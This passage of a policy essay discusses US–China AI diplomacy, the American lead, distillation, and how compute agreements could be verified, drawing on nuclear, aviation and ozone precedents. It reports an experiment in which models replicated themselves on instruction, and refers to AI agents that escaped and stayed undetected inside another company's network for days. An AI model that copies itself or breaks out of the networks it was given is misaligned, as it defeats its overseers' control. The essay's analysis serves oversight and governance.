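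### What Chinese scientists and developers think

Some of China's leading AI scientists hold views on AI risk close to those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024 they joined Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao in proposing "red lines" for AI. Their proposal would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and from helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

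In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, against the line on self-copying. They gave the models simple tools and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. This ability matters for escape, but the result doesn't show that the models could escape, because copying itself in a laboratory set up to allow it is much easier for a model than getting out of a guarded network. The study also shows that Chinese researchers publish uncomfortable findings about Chinese models.

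Chinese developers have warned publicly about catastrophe less often than Anthropic or OpenAI. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing and dedicated safety staff. In November 2025, in a rare public appearance by DeepSeek, its researcher Chen Deli said he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because he was concerned about jobs.

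### Excluded or unconvinced?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for Chinese cooperation in a global slowdown and for continued limits on selling China advanced chips. The chip limits drew most of the response. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

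The commerce ministry treated the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the US government. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also reports the views of three Chinese researchers whom Global Times consulted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

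Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a plan to widen that lead gives China little of the assurance that mutual restraint requires. Amodei would reply that democracies can safely slow down only while they are ahead, which explains why he wants the lead but gives China no reason to accept it.

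Fu made a broader case at the Security Council on 23 September, criticising "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and warning that exclusive technology blocs would lead to incompatible systems and standards, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. WAICO could cause the same problem if its members adopted standards that nobody else used. As early as December 2024, long before Amodei's essay, Fu had objected to a small number of countries deciding how to govern AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

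Most of these objections are to being denied chips or left out of the groups that write the rules. Fu and Amodei overlap a good deal on what the rules should contain. At the Council, Fu asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, while Amodei asked for common tests and incident reporting, as Hürriyet Daily News reported. Fu also wanted a consensus-based global system "as soon as possible", according to CNews, and said that technology giants should accept regulation by law and public oversight.

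The two sides disagree on two points of substance. Beijing considers the American warnings exaggerated, at least when they are used to justify restrictions on China, and it promotes open-source release, which several American plans would delay or limit. Its official replies to Amodei did not address whether China would slow its own developers.

China's record also suggests that exclusion is only part of the explanation, since it has attended international meetings without endorsing the documents they produced. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Chinese officials took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the closing statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. That September, China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul and declined to endorse a document that about 60 countries supported.

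Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. The two countries could cooperate in some ways without the United States lifting those restrictions, since neither needs the other's chips to report an accident or compare test methods. A joint slowdown would be much harder, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

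### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments published accounts of the meeting, but it produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment does not cover AI in early-warning systems, which could influence that decision, and neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

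Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of 2026, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, which the paper attributes mainly to how the talks were staffed. Unofficial contacts continued, and in October 2025 delegations at a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses risks "that no single country can address alone", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit organisation.

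Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, while China preferred technical talks to political ones. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead.

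Fudan University noted that trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks. Because they meet often, this channel is more stable than the one in Geneva. But it also ties AI safety to trade relations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

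The American and Chinese texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also lists the two leaders agreeing to use Trump's term. The Chinese government has kept using "AI" in its own accounts, so the reported agreement on the term is the clearest case of a claim that only one side has put in writing.

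### The incident channel

Commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". However, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and that it is unclear what they would tell each other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

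The channel would be most valuable if an escaped agent from one country broke into a network in the other, because the victim could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But a government can only tell the other about incidents it knows of. OpenAI was slow to notice the July break-in, and a Chinese developer could be just as slow. Congress has also not yet required developers to report such incidents to federal officials.

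Trump lowered expectations for the dialogue almost immediately. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. The two countries could exchange test methods without sharing models, so his plan is compatible with Trump's remarks, but it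 remains an American expectation and does not appear in the September texts.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese government also reported a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

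Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview, where he claimed that the leaders agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing from both? |
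|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Affirmed | Affirmed | Yes |
| Dialogue on AI and incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes |
| Using the term "super intelligence" (Washington, 2026) | Agreed | Uses "AI" | No |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expects it | Not in the September text | No |
| People involved in military decisions made with AI (Shenzhen, 2026) | Bessent, on television | Only general words on human control | No |

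Bessent's account is plausible because it fits what China says in public. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that Fu had told the Security Council in September that people should always have the final decision over military uses of AI. "Involved" is weaker, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. "Major" is undefined, so a single drone strike might not count.

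These details matter because China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Both governments could include the same sentence about military AI in their accounts of that meeting, as they did for nuclear weapons after Biden and Xi met in Lima.

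## Could an agreement be verified and enforced?

A government that slows its own AI developers risks helping a rival that does not. Amodei accepted this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The size of the lead therefore determines how long the United States could wait for an agreement with China and how much undetected cheating it could tolerate.

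### How long a lead lasts

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep working at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, they make six months of progress in a year while China makes twelve, so the lead lasts a year. A three-month lead lasts three months if they stop and six months if they work at half speed.

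If *L* is the lead in months, and *s* and *c* are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of normal, then:

time until the lead is gone = *L* / (*c* − *s*)

| Lead | Full stop | Half speed | Half speed, if China slows to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A year at half speed gives researchers six extra months before each new capability arrives, the same as a six-month stop. If China does not slow, American developers can delay by no more than their lead without falling behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a six-month lead is not enough unless China slows too. If China went to three-quarters speed, American developers could work at half speed for two years before losing that lead, which would delay new capabilities by a year.

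Analysts usually measure the American lead by how long ago American models were as good as China's best models are now. During a stop, what matters is how long China will need to match today's American models. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is harder to estimate. If Chinese developers progress at two-thirds of the American speed, they will need nine months to match six months of American progress.

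### How far behind China is

Most independent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the American frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap looks smaller on public tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The American testing centre CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that it did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

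After the summer's incidents, the gap in hacking ability matters most. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Epoch, however, measured GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as about six months behind in cybersecurity, according to Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations.

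The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could reach nine months as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American developers make their models harder to copy. On a broad index of tests, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Comparing published models also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the gap to account for this.

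Six months is therefore a reasonable central estimate and three is a cautious one, but nobody has said what lead would be sufficient. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian worries in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Her worry is reasonable, because nobody can judge whether a lead is long enough until someone says how long a delay they want.

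In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks the American lead of a few months matters less than computing power, in which he estimates that the United States leads China by nine to one. He calculates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If so, American developers could regain a lost lead. Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. But this advantage depends on export controls continuing to work, and Parrack adds that any lead is illusory if China can steal the models.

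### What distillation adds

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, chosen to target the skills it wants, and trains its own model on the replies, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains. Companies often do this with their own models. American officials object when Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale without permission.

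Training a model on a stronger model's outputs saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done the most computationally demanding work. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one study, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

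Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which starts from the finding that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation, so China would be roughly twice as far behind without it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain even more from following American developers, since they can also buy older training data cheaply and use methods that others have already proved.

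These estimates rest on thin evidence, mainly past links between computing power and capability and a few experiments such as DeepSeek's. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that copying explains their progress, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation had spread from universities into industry but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

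If the larger estimates are right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. In the formula, *c* would fall along with *s*, and the lead would last longer than in the simple calculation. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. Holding finished models back for testing would shorten the lead even less, since development would continue while Chinese developers waited for the models.

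This creates a tension between Amodei's two requests, that American developers slow down and that governments stop unauthorised distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

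Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, told his developers in July not to distil others' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He said copying could help them catch up but was unlikely to put them ahead, and he accepted that ByteDance would fall behind in the meantime.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification technology, explains that an agreement needs rules, an institution to enforce them and technical means of checking compliance. Most proposals focus on chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

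The agreement would set a threshold of computing power, and inspectors would watch every site that could exceed it. Ten thousand advanced chips could reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days, but a thousand would need almost four months and a hundred more than three years, so inspectors could ignore very small sites. But developers could link small sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several places, may make even small clusters useful for large runs.

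| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | Large clusters and missing chips | Smuggled chips, linked small sites, consumer hardware | Inspectors could count chips now, but have no complete register to count against |
| Data-centre inspection | Hidden rooms, moved chips, unexplained power use | Sites that nobody has declared | Visits and cameras are ordinary; tools that identify the work are immature |
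| Records of training runs | False statements about declared chips | Work on undeclared chips | Mostly research |
| Tests of released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Unreleased models | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff stay silent | Depends on legal protection, which varies by country |

Chip counts work best when inspectors can compare them with another source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tracking chips through every change of owner and asking data-centre suppliers for their records, since a large site also needs specialised parts that are hard to buy unnoticed. The White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. If that is true, a chip register that covered only China would have missed those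 chips. A useful register has to cover countries that rent out computing power as well as those that develop models.

Inspectors would compare data centres with their declared designs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. This could reveal a room built to hide chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and calls for continuous on-site checks, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It compares this with American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government inspector present. These measurements give clues about what the chips are doing, but a cluster serving millions of customers can look much like one training a model.

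Inspectors would need the records of a training run to know more. A developer would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. If the developer had lied about a fraction *f* of the parts, the chance of catching at least one lie in *n* checks would be:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer lied in 5% of the parts of its account, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. That is encouraging, but inspectors would need access to the code, data and trained model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant hardware that could confirm how a chip was used without revealing everything it had computed.

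The draft treaty gives its own technical body the task of developing better verification methods, so it doesn't presuppose that they are ready. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues) likewise lists faster development of verification technology as one of seven areas in which the United States should prepare. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether the methods could work technically, not whether governments would let foreign inspectors in, which is probably the harder problem for the United States and China.

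Tests of released models need no such permission. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, was able to test the abilities and safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own because anyone could download the model. An agreement could begin with these tests now. They would reveal whether a country had released dangerous models, but not whether it was keeping them for its army.

Whistleblowers complement the technical checks because they can report a project even if it uses only small clusters. But they are the least reliable source, because an employee who exposed a secret state project would take a great personal risk, especially in China.

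The American lead affects how good verification has to be. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed and China secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month on the United States for every month that inspectors fail to notice. If they take three months to notice, China gains six weeks, so a six-month American lead would shrink but not disappear. China is already behind, so any American cheating would widen the gap from the start. China may therefore need inspections of American developers more than anything else in a deal, although American officials mostly worry about Chinese cheating.

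### Open-weight models and better algorithms

Open-weight models are easy to test after release but impossible to recall, so Chinese developers would have to submit their models to somebody they trust before releasing them.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have also been only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's overall index. An agreement that slowed only closed models would therefore give defenders about four months between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its free distribution. This is a reason to include open release in any deal from the beginning, but China would resist that clause most, since open models are part of what it offers developing countries.

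Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computing power, is a separate problem because inspectors cannot count ideas and a training method can be sent by email. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, an illustrative rate that may be too low. A run that needs 10,000 chips for 12 days today would need about 1,100 chips in two years and fewer than 400 in three, so a fixed computing threshold would miss it.

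Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary companies. They could limit experiments as well as large training runs, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers with less computing power find it harder to run experiments. Amodei's embedded evaluators would handle the problem better than chip inspectors, since they would see new methods inside the company. But a Chinese developer would have to admit them, and companies on both sides would have reason to fear industrial espionage.

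### Rewards and penalties

Verification only lets a government detect cheating. In the race model, an agreement holds when a player loses more than it gains by breaking it, so negotiators need something to offer and something to withhold.

Chips are the obvious reward, but they also speed up AI development in the country that receives them. Beijing has shown less interest in them than Washington might hope. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that it has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips to develop its own industry. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres would be safer than selling chips, because the owner can switch off access if the customer breaks the rules. However, the restrictions on remote access that the US Commerce Department introduced in November make such rentals harder.

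Access to American models is worth little to a country whose developers already learn from them, and China's open models are free to everyone else. Access to American markets is worth more. But Semafor reported in August that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries stay out of Beijing's AI framework. If Washington uses its influence to make countries choose sides, it has less left to get them to comply with safety rules.

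In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), published by Lawfare, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Amodei, by contrast, would restrict China's access to chips anyway, to preserve the lead. Restrictions that continue whatever China does give it no reason to agree. American negotiators would have to say in advance which restrictions would end under a deal, and a president would have to be willing to end them.

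Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, but by mid-September the administration had not imposed any. China can retaliate against such pressure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing could restrict rare earths, and that the American AI boom depends on Chinese data-centre components. This mutual dependence makes one-sided pressure risky. It might also help an agreement last, because each government could punish a breach by the other without an international court.

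### Democracies first, or China from the start?

Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies, then coordinate with China as far as possible. In an essay about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because those who lead can shape the rules. A coalition also has practical advantages, because its members could agree on tests quickly, inspect each other's data centres and find the faults in their methods before using them with a rival.

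The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, objects that rules for risks this large must apply beyond the coalition. It wants the UN General Assembly to start talks on verification before the next major advance in capability, and it wants a body with broader membership to certify the most dangerous systems. That would give poorer countries a say, but talks among 193 members would almost certainly take longer than six months.

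The coalition's short lead is a reason to talk to China now. Treaties take years, and a six-month lead may last only a year if the coalition slows AI development to half speed. A coalition that spent that year on its own rules before approaching Beijing could use up the time its slowdown was meant to provide. China could join at once in reporting incidents and comparing tests of released models, perhaps through the existing US–China channel, since these reveal few secrets. Negotiators could leave inspections of data centres until trust and technology improve.

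A coalition can still be useful during those talks if China would be free to join on the same terms as other members, but a coalition meant to keep China behind cannot offer it any terms for joining.

### The nuclear precedent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the IAEA checks that they comply. Nuclear plants report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors measure the material, seal it and install cameras.

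States joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because their neighbours were also promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and because the treaty protected their access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also had an American security guarantee, and the existing nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Nuclear inspection has a mixed record. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq's case shows that counting the chips in declared data centres would not be enough to verify an agreement on AI.

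The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest on who accepts inspection. That treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and imposed full inspections on every other member. An AI agreement would have to bind the two countries strongest in AI first. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the treaty lasted only until 2019, when Trump withdrew the United States and accused Russia of cheating. Enriched uranium is also rare and difficult to make, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it in minutes.

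### Civil aviation

The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards. Each country certifies its own airlines and aircraft, and other countries accept the certificates if they meet the standards. The agency audits national regulators but cannot ground a plane. Governments enforce the standards. The United States, for example, can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if that country's regulator falls short.

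Countries joined because their airlines need permission to land abroad. This system is the best model for proposals that use market access, such as Altman's certificates and Macron's conditions, and it has lasted through wars and rivalries. But it depends heavily on the certifying country. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Letting AI developers choose their own evaluators could cause the same loss of trust.

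However, aviation rules don't require any country to give up a military or economic lead, and making airliners safer doesn't put a country behind its rivals. Plane crashes are also public, and investigators can recover the wreckage, whereas OpenAI's agents were inside another company's network for days before OpenAI noticed. A country can also refuse to let a foreign airliner land, but people there can download an open-weight model without such permission.

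### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member state has joined it. Members report how much of these chemicals they produce and trade, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal production, and emissions fell.

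The Montreal Protocol gave countries strong reasons to join. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, gave developing countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, paid for their transition through a common fund. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made the ban affordable and gave some companies a commercial interest in it.

The trade rule and the fund would both suit AI. A coalition could sell advanced chips only to members and pay for data centres in poorer countries that accept inspection, which would also address the requests they made in Bridgetown. But the protocol's best check has no equivalent for AI, because other countries can't detect an illegal training run by measuring the atmosphere. Countries also have no substitute for a more capable model. They could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but a country that slows its AI development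 gives up some of the economic and military advantage it was competing for.
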